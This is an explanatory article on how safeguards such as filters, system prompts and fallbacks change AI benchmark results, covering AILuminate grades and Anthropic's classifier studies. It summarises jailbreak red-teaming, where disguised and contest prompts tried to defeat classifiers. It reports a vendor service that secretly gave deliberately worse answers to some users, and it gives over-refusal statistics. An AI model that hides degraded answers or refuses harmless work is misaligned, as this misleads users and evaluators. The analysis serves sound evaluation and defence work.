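# Guarded and raw endpoints in AI benchmarks: which configuration is tested and what the results allow one to compare

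## Models, safeguards and endpoints

An AI benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers and, usually, a public table of scores. Companies consult these tables when choosing a product, and governments consult them to judge how dangerous a new system might be. The benchmark operator is the organisation that runs the test, sets its rules and publishes the results. Each row of the table names a model, such as "Claude Opus 5", and readers tend to take the score as a fact about that model.

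A benchmark score often measures more than the language model. The model itself is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and a computer uses to answer a prompt. The company that offers the model, the vendor, usually gives customers an endpoint rather than this file. An endpoint is an address where software sends requests and receives answers, and the vendor places filters, standing instructions and routing rules between it and the weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) likens the model to an engine and the system to the whole product around it, including filters. A vendor can run the same weights behind filters at one endpoint and without them at another, and the two endpoints may get different scores on the same test.

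### The path of one request

When someone asks a commercial AI service whether a piece of code contains a security hole, the vendor's software first checks their account, which can determine which system answers. The account hardly matters for everyday questions. Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that government bodies vetted through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme get special versions of the company's models with fewer guardrails. Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware key. Those who don't drop back to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

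The question then passes through an input filter, often called a classifier, which estimates whether a text falls into a forbidden category. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists several ways to build one. The vendor can instruct an ordinary language model to judge each request, train a smaller model for that task, or use a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activity instead of on the text. Using an ordinary language model is easy to set up but expensive to run at volume. Probes cost almost nothing to run, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that vendors generally have to retrain them for each new model version. With any of these designs, the vendor must also choose a threshold, and a stricter one stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

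If the request passes, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a set of standing instructions about tone, tasks and limits that the user usually doesn't see. The vendor writes the system prompt for its own chat application, and a business that builds a product on the vendor's programming interface (the API) writes its own. The model then answers the request or declines to.

An output filter checks the model's answer, in some designs while the model is still producing it, so that the vendor can cut it off partway. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers around the model and offline abuse detection. Its developer guide for GPT-6 Astra also describes monitoring that runs alongside the conversation and raises alerts. Offline checks can lead to a user losing their account, but they come too late to change an answer the user already has, so they will rarely change a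 benchmark score.

What happens when a filter flags a request depends on the vendor's rules and on whether the request came through an application or the API. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same weights, describes what happens with Fable 5. In the web, desktop and mobile applications, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and the user sees a notice. This is called a fallback. The API by default blocks the request and returns a coded reason, but developers can opt in to the fallback. Our engineer would therefore get a weaker model's answer in the app and, by default, no answer through the API, even though the weights and the filter are the same. For this reason, testers use the term "system under test", as does the safety benchmark AILuminate, for everything between the prompt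 and the answer, with all settings fixed.

### Safeguards in the weights and outside them

Some of the protection on this path is in the model's weights. A vendor can remove dangerous material, such as detailed accounts of weapons development, from the training data. This has limits because much of the same material is useful in medicine or computer security, and a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous capability from harmless parts. After that training, the vendor can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals and then rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. Refusal training changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo refusal training.

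Filters, classifiers and routing rules are external safeguards. They are separate software, and removing them requires no training. The practical difference between the two kinds of safeguard is who can remove them.

| Safeguard | Vendor | Business customer | Anyone who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Only by training again | No, but can supply missing facts in the prompt | Partly, by further training |
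| Refusal training | Yes, by keeping a version without it | Only through a fine-tuning service, which the vendor can screen | Yes, by further training |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Only with the vendor's permission | Yes, by not installing them |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes, on the API | Yes |
| Fallback | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

The last column applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some developers also publish a companion filter, but nobody has to use it. A score measured with the filter applies to people who keep it, and is weak evidence about people who have a reason to remove it.

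With closed models, the external layer has a different weakness as evidence because the vendor can change it from one day to the next. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after the model's release and being downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. A benchmark of biology questions could have given two different scores in one week under the same model name.

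### Three versions of one model

A helpful-only model has had little or no refusal training. Usually only the vendor and government testers can use it, and they do so because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5 when biologists and chemists tested how far the model could help with weapons. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. It was also an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic expected its dangerous capabilities to match the final model's but did not compare the two directly.

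A raw endpoint gives access to the released model with its refusal training but without external safeguards. A guarded endpoint adds those safeguards to the same model.

A model behind a raw endpoint can still refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test that comes close to a raw endpoint. The company sent the model harmful requests with no system prompt and without the filters it uses in production. Of the answers, 96.34% were harmless, so the violation rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, was 3.66%. When Anthropic added the system prompt of its consumer application, the violation rate fell to 1.46%, while over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declined, rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. Some of this gap may have another cause, because the first figure pools runs with the model's "thinking" mode on and off,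 while the second has it always on. Even so, raw endpoints with and without a system prompt are different systems under test, and the word "raw" alone does not show which one an operator used.

Vendors also sell versions that fall between raw and guarded. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced a programme for selected biology researchers with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on, so an endpoint can be raw for some subjects and guarded for others. OpenAI has split its programme for security work into two tiers, as ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes. One gives a wider group of organisations the general models, and the other offers specialised models for finding flaws.

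Users often cannot tell which version they have reached. The clearest evidence comes from Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with one safeguard that users could not see. When the service detected a request about building frontier language models, it gave a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. Willison (2026) preserved the system card's original wording, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that outsiders learned of them from a paragraph in that 319-page document. Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic was affected. After a day of protest, it apologised and made the safeguard visible.

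According to Understanding AI, critics worried that the secrecy would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model, and their concern was reasonable. Someone running a benchmark on the engineering of AI training would have recorded a low score and attributed it to the model's lack of ability. The affected requests are rare in ordinary traffic, but a specialised benchmark can consist entirely of them.

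The episode, which the vendor itself disclosed, shows that an API answer without a notice may come from a service with no filter or from one with a hidden filter. One episode at one vendor doesn't show that hidden filters are common. A polite refusal is also ambiguous, since it may come from the model or be a stock phrase that a classifier triggers. An operator can count blocks if the vendor labels them, but otherwise has to rely on what the vendor reports.

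### What a benchmark operator measures

The operator writes or collects the prompts, fixes the settings and the number of attempts, sends the prompts to an endpoint, has people or software grade the answers, and publishes the scores. It may buy ordinary access, or the vendor may submit a version for testing. Vendors also run public benchmarks and publish the results beside their rivals' results. Anthropic generally takes the figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, so a single table can reflect several testers' choices about how to run the tests.

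A capability test, the first of three kinds discussed here, measures how much a system can do. In one Anthropic test, Opus 5 had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, and it succeeded in 131 of 250 trials. A safeguard can usually only lower a capability score or leave it unchanged, because a blocked task counts as a failure and a fallback substitutes a weaker model's answer.

A test of plain harmful requests measures how often the system gives a harmful answer when someone asks for one without trying to trick it. The figures above for Opus 5 come from a test of this kind, with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and a parallel set of harmless prompts to detect over-refusal. In such tests, a safeguard lowers the violation rate and often raises over-refusal.

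The remaining kind of test measures resistance to deliberate attack. A person or a program repeatedly tries to get forbidden help and adapts to each failure. In Anthropic's version, an attacking program can make up to 400 calls and is told when a filter blocks it. An automatic check then determines whether the program reached its goal. A safeguard lowers the attacker's success rate because the attacker must get past the filter as well as the model's own refusals. A good result on plain requests does not carry over to this test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model which refuses a direct request may comply when someone disguises the request.

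These tests call for different configurations, and Anthropic used different ones for Opus 5. It ran the Firefox test with the default protections off, sent the plain requests to the model without production filters, and ran the attacks against the safeguarded system, using an earlier snapshot of the model. Each choice suits its purpose, since a filter would have hidden the hacking skill in the Firefox test, and the attacks were meant to test the safeguards. But all the results are reported under the name "Claude Opus 5", and the combined scores would not describe any product a customer can buy.

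Anthropic chose "depending on context" whether to test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and labeled each result with the model tested. It kept the two-version arrangement for the later 5.1 pair. A vendor can explain such choices in a document of a few hundred pages, but it gets only one row in a public results table. The vendor may have a helpful-only model in the laboratory, a raw endpoint for a few partners and a guarded endpoint for everyone else, so either the vendor or the benchmark operator must choose which one the row describes.

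## When two benchmark results can be compared

Suppose a results table shows a violation rate of 3% for one AI product and 6% for another. These rates can help a company choose a chatbot for its help desk, because the company wants to know how often the product it would install gives harmful answers. But they don't show which underlying model is safer, since guardrails can also affect a product's rate. They can therefore mislead a researcher studying refusal training, who wants to know how the model responds without guardrails.

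### Three senses of comparability

The simplest comparison uses identical settings. The operator sends every system the same prompts, with the same system prompt or none, the same number of attempts and the same temperature (how much randomness there is in the choice of words). The same grader marks all the answers. This equalises everything the operator controls, but not what each vendor has put behind its endpoint.

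An operator can compare the same layer of each product, either raw endpoints with raw endpoints or guarded endpoints with guarded ones. Comparing raw endpoints suits researchers, because filters would hide differences between the models. For closed models, this comparison usually requires the vendor's help, since customers can rarely switch the filters off. Some benchmarks put entries in separate divisions so that different kinds of systems aren't ranked together.

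The help desk company needs to compare the products as customers receive them, including any filters, instructions and fallbacks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends testing finished applications this way, with evaluators accessing the system as its users do and reproducing its tools and filters. It also lists comparing such results as an open problem, because they depend so heavily on the particular deployment.

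Using the same settings, testing the same layer and testing what customers receive can be conflicting aims. For example, vendor A might filter every request and give customers no way to turn the filter off, while vendor B sells its filter as an optional extra. If an operator sends both the same plain request, the settings are identical, but only A's answers have passed a filter. To compare the raw layer, the operator must persuade A to switch its filter off, and the result then describes something no customer can buy. To compare the guarded layer, the operator must turn on an option for B alone, so the settings differ. Because some of B's customers use the filter and others don't, a fair table of products as received would need two rows for B and one for A.

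### The arithmetic of a guarded score

If an external safeguard does nothing except block harmful answers, the guarded violation rate follows from two other figures:

guarded violation rate = raw violation rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the model's harmful answers that the safeguard stops. In an invented example for the two vendors, each model is given 1,000 test prompts. Model A gives 120 harmful answers, and its filter stops 90 of them, so 30 reach the user. Model B gives only 60, but its filter stops 12, so 48 reach the user.

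| | A | B | Lower violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw violation rate | 12% | 6% | B |
| Catch rate | 75% | 20% | |
| Guarded violation rate | 3% | 4.8% | A |

B has the better model, but A has the better guarded product. Both rankings are correct, but one can't be used to infer the other. Model A gives twice as many harmful answers as model B before filtering, so A's guarded product is better only if its filter lets through less than half the share that B's does. B's filter lets through 80% of harmful answers, so A's must let through less than 40%, or catch more than 60%.

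Now take the table from the start, with 3% for one product and 6% for the other. It could arise from testing A behind its filter and B without one, as happens when the operator sends both the same plain request. The gap of −3 percentage points then combines two effects:

(guarded A − raw B) = (raw A − raw B) + (guarded A − raw A)

−3 = +6 − 9

Without safeguards, model A's rate of harmful answers is 6 points higher than model B's. A's filter removes three quarters of its harmful answers, which lowers its rate by 9 points. A's filtered rate is therefore 3 points lower than B's unfiltered rate, and a reader who attributes this gap to the models themselves would wrongly conclude that A is the safer model.

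This split requires A's raw rate, which the table doesn't contain. If A had a raw rate of 4% and a filter that caught a quarter of its harmful answers, its guarded rate would also be 3%. A would then be the safer of the two models, but the published numbers would be the same.

The gap can also be divided using guarded B as the midpoint. Guarded A is 1.8 points below guarded B, and guarded B is 1.2 points below raw B, which again adds up to 3. This version is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for B's filter, because it shows how much of A's lead would remain with that filter in place. The size of "the safeguard effect" therefore depends on which safeguard is meant, and an operator who reports such a figure should name the two configurations compared.

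The formula holds only for blocking, because a fallback model's answers may also be harmful. Suppose A's filter flags 150 of the 1,000 prompts, including the 90 that would have drawn harmful answers, and the fallback model answers 20 of the 150 harmfully. Users then see 50 harmful answers, instead of the 30 they would see if the same prompts were blocked. A's guarded rate is 5%, slightly worse than B's 4.8%. The formula doesn't apply to a system prompt either, because a system prompt changes what the model writes. An operator who adds one should measure the raw rate again.

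### Why a catch rate may not carry over

Applying a filter's catch rate on one model to another model's raw rate can give a wrong prediction, because the catch rate depends on the model as well as the filter. A filter will usually stop a blatant harmful answer more easily than a subtle one, and models differ in which kind they produce. If refusal training has already removed most of a model's blatant answers, the harmful answers that remain may be the ones a filter tends to miss.

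Suppose A's filter stops 90% of blatant harmful answers and 30% of subtle ones. Model A gave 120 harmful answers, 90 blatant and 30 subtle, so the filter stops 81 blatant and 9 subtle answers, which gives the 75% catch rate above. Model B gave 60 harmful answers, 10 blatant and 50 subtle. If vendor B buys the same filter, it stops 9 blatant and 15 subtle answers, a catch rate of only 40%.

B's guarded rate is 3.6%, not the 1.5% one would predict by applying the 75% figure. It is higher than A's 3%, even though both products now use the same filter and B's model is safer than A's when neither is filtered.

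Differences in filter design can also affect whether two results can be compared. Vendors usually retrain a probe for each new model version, so its catch rate on the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The catch rate also depends on the test prompts. A filter that covers weapons but not financial advice will have a high catch rate on a benchmark of weapons questions and a low one on a benchmark about money, even with the same model behind it.

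The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model on the same prompts with and without the filter. The safety benchmark AILuminate contains two such pairs of tests.

### How AILuminate defines a system

AILuminate, run by the nonprofit MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. For each language, the official test has 1,000 hidden prompts in each of 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of AI models then judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. The prompts represent users with little or moderate skill, so the benchmark is more like a test of plain requests than a test of determined attack.

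MLCommons defines the system under test as a "complete, fixed instantiation of an AI chatbot", which includes its filters, temperature and system prompt. Changing any element that affects the workflow creates a different system under test. By this rule, Fable 5 became a different system when Anthropic adjusted its filters after release.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which govern how vendors may advertise their grades, have a rule for comparing different systems, separate from the definition that determines whether two results belong to the same system. Two official results are compatible if they come from the same version of the same benchmark, in the same language. The configurations don't have to match, so a vendor may compare its filtered product's grade with that of a rival's unfiltered model. The vendor must name the system it tested, but the guidelines' sample sentence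 gives only a product name and version number, not whether the system includes filters.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the benchmark, also states that an advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. If the vendor adds a new system prompt, it must present the resulting system as untested. MLCommons can check this by technical means and by asking vendors for periodic declarations. The rule helps buyers know that the product on sale is the one that was graded, but it doesn't help researchers compare two models at the same layer.

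### The labels

MLCommons used four labels to describe the configurations on the first results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. In a later version of the page, it replaced them with two classes, which it calls bare models and AI systems.

| Label | What MLCommons tested | Can a reader tell whether a filter was on? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A standalone model | Yes, there was none |
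| API | One or more models, other protections, or both, through an API | No |
| API with options | The same, with options set as the developer instructs | Only if the entry names the option |
| Recipe | Models, other protections, or both, set up as the developer instructs | Only if the entry names the parts |
| Bare model (later) | A standalone model with no external filtering | Yes, there was none |
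| AI system (later) | A whole system, which may include filters | No |

In the later classes, a bare model has no outside filter by definition, so two bare models can be compared at the raw layer. An AI system "may include" guardrails but need not, so two entries in that class can differ as much as A with its compulsory filter and B without its optional one.

In both versions, MLCommons tells readers to consult the developer's documentation and consider the grade for the configuration they use. This is good advice for buyers who control the configuration and know what it contains, but it is hard to follow for those who buy access through an API and can't see what the vendor runs behind it.

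### What a grade measures

AILuminate grades systems rather than ranking them by violation rate. Most grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues build the reference from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. They use the worse of the two scores as the reference rate, both overall and for each category.

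The report page for GPT-4o mini, MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, prints the edges of the grades as percentages for each category. Two categories show how far they vary:

| Grade | Violations relative to the reference system | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No ratio, a fixed limit instead | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
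| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times | 0.1–5.6% | 0.1–12.2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 5.6–16.7% | 12.2–36.6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 16.7–33.3% | 36.6–73.2% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | Above 33.3% | Above 73.2% |

The grade boundaries imply reference rates of about 11% for hate and 24% for weapons. A system can therefore earn a Good on weapons even when the grader has marked more than a third of its answers as violations. The true rates are probably lower, because Ghosh and colleagues tuned the grader to miss as few harmful answers as possible, which makes it wrongly mark many harmless ones. They argue that this has limited effect on the grades because the same bias raises the reference system's rate.

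The bias can still distort a measured catch rate. Suppose 40 of the 120 model A answers graded harmful were actually harmless. If a filter blocks 60 of the 80 harmful answers and none of the 40 harmless ones, 60 answers graded harmful remain, 40 of them harmless. The measured rate falls from 12% to 6%, so the filter appears to catch half of the harmful answers when it catches three quarters. A filter that made the same mistakes as the grader would also block the 40 harmless answers, and would look better without stopping any more harm.

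MLCommons has good reason to forbid comparisons across languages, because the ratio also makes a system's grade depend on the language. In MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, the French report page for one of the Mistral systems, the Good band for weapons runs from 15.1% to 45.2%. A system with a 40% violation rate in that category would be graded Good in French and Fair in English.

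### The Mistral results

The first English results, for version 1.0, covered 15 systems, nearly all from 2024. They are now history as a guide to products. Two models from the French company Mistral AI appeared in two configurations each, and they remain useful as a test of what a grade can reveal about a filter. MLCommons gave these grades:

| Model | Through the API | With output moderation |
|---|---|---|
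| Mistral Large 24.11 | Fair | Good |
| Ministral 8B 24.10 | Fair | Good |

Each row keeps the model constant, so the model difference in the earlier split is zero and the change should reflect the added protection. "Output moderation" means an output filter, and MLCommons labelled these entries as recipes. The label doesn't identify the filter, though Mistral AI offers its own moderation classifier at separate endpoints, which sorts text into nine categories of undesirable content. Customers who want that protection must call the classifier and decide what to do with flagged answers. The unmoderated grade is therefore relevant to customers who call only the model, and the moderated grade to those who add moderation.

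Both models rose by one grade, but that does not show how large the effect was. Fair covers 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate, and Good covers 0.5 to 1.5 times. A system that went from 1.51 to 1.49 times the reference rate would rise from Fair to Good with only about 1% fewer violating answers. A system that went from just under 3 times to just over 0.5 times would also rise by one grade, but with about 83% fewer, since 1 − 0.5/3 is about 0.83. If the moderation only blocked answers, its measured catch rate could therefore lie anywhere between almost zero and 83%.

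Moderation may also have helped the two Mistral models by very different amounts. It could have removed a twentieth of Mistral Large's violations and three quarters of Ministral's, and the table would be the same. The larger model might have had the lower violation rate in both configurations, or in neither.

A difference of two grades is more informative. Tested through their APIs, Claude 3.5 Haiku was graded Very Good (at most 0.5 times the reference rate) and Mistral Large was graded Fair (at least 1.5 times the reference rate). Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore had at least 67% fewer answers marked as violations. The reference rate cancels out because both systems were tested on the same version in the same language. But the figure compares the two services, so a filter behind either API could account for part of the difference.

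All these limits assume that the measured rates are exact. Ghosh and colleagues report that the grader's mistakes were the largest source of error they observed, and they warn that the error band of one result can span several grades. The band widens as a system's violation rate rises, so a Fair grade is less certain than a Good one. Error alone could produce a one-grade rise near the edge of a grade. It is less likely to have produced the rise in both Mistral pairs, and a filter on harmful answers should raise grades anyway. The grades are therefore decent evidence that moderation helped, though they give only a poor estimate of how much.

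Publishing each system's violation rate would narrow the range considerably. If the 12,000 prompts behaved like independent random draws, chance in their selection would shift a 5% rate by only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. The report pages give the grade boundaries as numbers, but not the tested system's own rate. Ghosh and colleagues left the results out of their paper because MLCommons may update them when problems arise. The benchmark therefore does not report the size of the moderation effect, although it ran both tests needed to calculate it.

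In the French results, Mistral Large with output moderation was rated Very Good and Google's Gemma 2 9b, a bare model, was rated Good. In the first English results, the two grades were reversed. The French page has no entry for Mistral Large without moderation, so a reader can't tell whether the model, the filter or the reference rate explains the moderated system's higher grade in French.

### What "API" leaves unknown

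Eight of the 15 systems in the first English results were labeled simply "API". The label describes how MLCommons reached the system but doesn't show whether the vendor filtered prompts or answers, added a system prompt or sent some requests to another model. MLCommons tests every system by sending prompts and reading responses, and doesn't ask for the vendor's code. Ghosh and colleagues list the resulting mixture of guarded and raw systems among the benchmark's limitations, noting that an API gives developers an opportunity to add safeguards.

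Later results suggest that the "API" label covered different configurations. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE were both labeled "API" and graded Very Good in the first results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, divides a later set of AILuminate's English results into systems with external guardrails, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and systems without them, including Phi 3.5 MoE. Unless MLCommons changed how it accessed the Phi model between the two sets, the first results gave the same label and grade to a guarded system and a raw model.

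Companies other than the vendor can host an open-weight model such as Phi, and each host can add its own filters or leave them out. A reader who sees "API" beside such a model also needs the name of the host and the date of the test.

Stanford HAI calls the two groups "not directly comparable" because they contain different models under different conditions. This is sound advice for a researcher who wants to rank the models, and MLCommons' looser rule on compatibility would mislead them. But the looser rule suits a buyer choosing between Claude with Anthropic's filters and Phi with none, for whom Stanford HAI's advice is too strict. The two grades describe the buyer's options, provided that the buyer would run Phi without a filter and neither system has changed since the test.

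Comparing grades from different dates requires the reference rate for each. In the results Stanford HAI reports, Mistral Large with guardrails is graded Very Good, one grade above the moderated Mistral Large in the first English results. The two may be different releases of the model, or MLCommons may have revised the grader or the reference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to improve over the years, which would lower the grade of a product that hadn't changed. MLCommons requires vendors to give the date on which they retrieved a grade.

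### The benchmark in 2026

As of June 2026, MLCommons offered public results in English and French and was still developing its Chinese and Hindi versions. It had also announced a policy on which systems to benchmark. MLCommons says the policy is meant to balance giving developers advance notice and a practice test against publishing timely results on as many systems as possible. Some vendors have nevertheless kept their systems out of the benchmark.

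MLCommons also divides its Chinese-language trial results into AI systems and bare models. In May 2026, the results page listed two AI systems, both rated Very Good. Of the 13 bare models, one was rated Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. Filters that reduce violations could explain this pattern, but so could better underlying models in the two AI systems.

MLCommons withheld the names of the systems and models because the Chinese test is still in development, so readers can't check whether an AI system and a bare model share the same weights. If any do, MLCommons could mark those rows as a pair without naming the vendor. Readers could use the pairs to separate the effect of the safeguard from the difference between models.

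## How much safeguards and settings change measured risk

MLCommons tested two Mistral models with and without a filter but published only the grades, so readers can tell little about the size of the filter's effect. Anthropic has published rates from the same kind of comparison, and they show a very large effect on a narrow set of questions.

### One model with and without classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The forbidden content here was information about chemical weapons.

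They then sent the model 5,681 disguised versions of ten forbidden questions, using disguises kept out of the filters' training data. They dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. To measure over-refusal, they randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 86% | 4.4% |
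| Refusals in ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The 4.4% comes from a later summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma and colleagues give it as "less than 5%". The formula in the previous section gives a catch rate of about 95%. The model, the prompts and the grading stayed the same, so the classifiers account for the whole 82-point drop. But the thousands of prompts contained only ten underlying questions, all from the subject the filters were built for. The result is weak evidence about how well a filter would work against fraud or self-harm.

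The rise in refusals is about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. It is also an average over people who mostly never mention chemistry. In a separate sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. False alarms on exam questions rose with difficulty. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. A research chemist would therefore run into this filter regularly, even though a typical customer would hardly notice it.

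Classifiers that cover more subjects appear to block more ordinary traffic. When the same team trained classifiers to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the classifiers blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. An earlier prototype with the same coverage refused about 44%, because the researchers had made it as strict as possible for a public contest in which people tried to defeat it.

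Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the contestants' prompts on all three versions of the model. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16%, and the model with refusal training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. On prompts from determined attackers, then, the raw endpoint was nearly as permissive as the helpful-only model, and the external safeguards accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers.

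The raw violation rate was 14% on the contest prompts and 86% on the automated ones, although the models were closely related. The researchers think the contest figure is low because contestants had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, often changing what they asked. The classifiers caught about 95% of violations in both tests, but because the raw rates differed, this lowered the violation rate by 13.5 points in one and 82 in the other. The 13.5-point drop alone doesn't show whether the filter was poor or the prompts rarely produced violations even without it. The prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so its catch rate means little without its over-refusal rate.

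The main test in the same study counted an attack as stopped if the filter stepped in at any point, but a filter that cuts off an answer partway has already let the user read the beginning. A later check of 10,000 answers found 117 (1.17%) in which the visible part was already harmful. During the contest, an error in the service also let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) through after the filter had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed that error, because the classifier was working properly.

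### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The first uses separate input and output filters, as in the 2025 study. The second, an "exchange classifier", evaluates the question and answer together. In the third, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The fourth, the production version, replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe. The researchers paid people to attack each system and counted serious failures, defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

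| Design | Model behind it | Serious failures | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Added computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

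The cost saving is very large and hard to dispute, but the safety gain is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious failures. The testers found one, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the failure rate had not changed. The model changed along with the filter. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifier's strength mostly determines the strength of the whole system. That is plausible for attacks that easily get past refusal training, but the table can't confirm it because it doesn't show the same filter on two different models.

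Anthropic's summary describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 2025 rate of 0.38%. In the table, the older design refuses 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Different thresholds probably explain much of the gap between the two starting points. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their filters to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations, while Sharma and colleagues had allowed several times as much. The same design can thus have very different over-refusal rates depending on the threshold its owner chooses. The 0.05% includes everything the filter flagged in a month of real traffic, including any requests that were rightly flagged, so the rate of false alarms may be lower.

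A small study outside Anthropic, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), found a much weaker effect. It tested an open-weight Mistral model with a general-purpose filter off and at two settings, using 50 malware requests and 50 prompts designed to defeat refusal training. Harmful answers to the malware requests fell from 48% with the filter off to 44% at one setting and 38% at the other. For the other prompts, they fell from 98% to 90% at both settings.

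These figures are hard to interpret because the same classifier filtered and graded the answers, a weakness that Abdulkadir acknowledges. They are more useful as a warning about graders than as an estimate of what filters do. At the first setting, the filter replaced every answer that the classifier scored at 0.5 or above with a standard refusal. If the grading used the same cutoff, the 44% of answers still counted as harmful must have been those refusals.

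### The same question through the app and the API

Outsiders can rarely switch off a vendor's filter, but they can put the same question to the chat application and to the API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 statements and questions on subjects such as religion, politics, hate speech and crime. During one week of October 2025, they sent each one to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, both through the API and by hand in the web application. GPT-4o then compared each model's two answers and judged whether either had been moderated, meaning that the service had held something back.

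| | Web | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18% | 9% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 13% |

For ChatGPT, the difference is five statements out of a hundred, which could easily be chance. The gap for Gemini is more persuasive. A second automatic judge, a small classifier trained to recognise moderated text, also found more moderation on the web, but its rates of 82% for web answers and 58% for API answers were very different from the first judge's. Human annotators often disagreed with the automatic judges too. For ChatGPT, they chose the same option as Claude Haiku 4.5, out of four, in only 14% of cases. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

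Even a precisely measured gap between the web and API results would not isolate the effect of a filter, because the prompts were also delivered differently. Lipphardt and colleagues used the same opening instruction on both routes, but sent it as a system prompt on the API and as part of the user's message on the web. The web application may also add its own system prompt. The API was not a raw endpoint either, since it blocked every attempt to use Gemini as one of the study's judges on safety grounds.

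AI companies have pointed to differences between their chatbots and their APIs. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies told the outlet in 2024 that it had missed their safer election answers because it used their APIs. Representatives of Meta and Google said they expected the consumer chatbots to best reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic said its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

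The explanation is reasonable, since an API test can miss protections that exist only in the app. But measuring how much those protections matter would require error rates for the same questions in both the API and the app. A wrong polling date is also a mistake rather than a forbidden answer, so a safeguard against it has to supply the right date. The calculation for filters that block harmful answers therefore doesn't apply.

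### Answer formats and scaffolds

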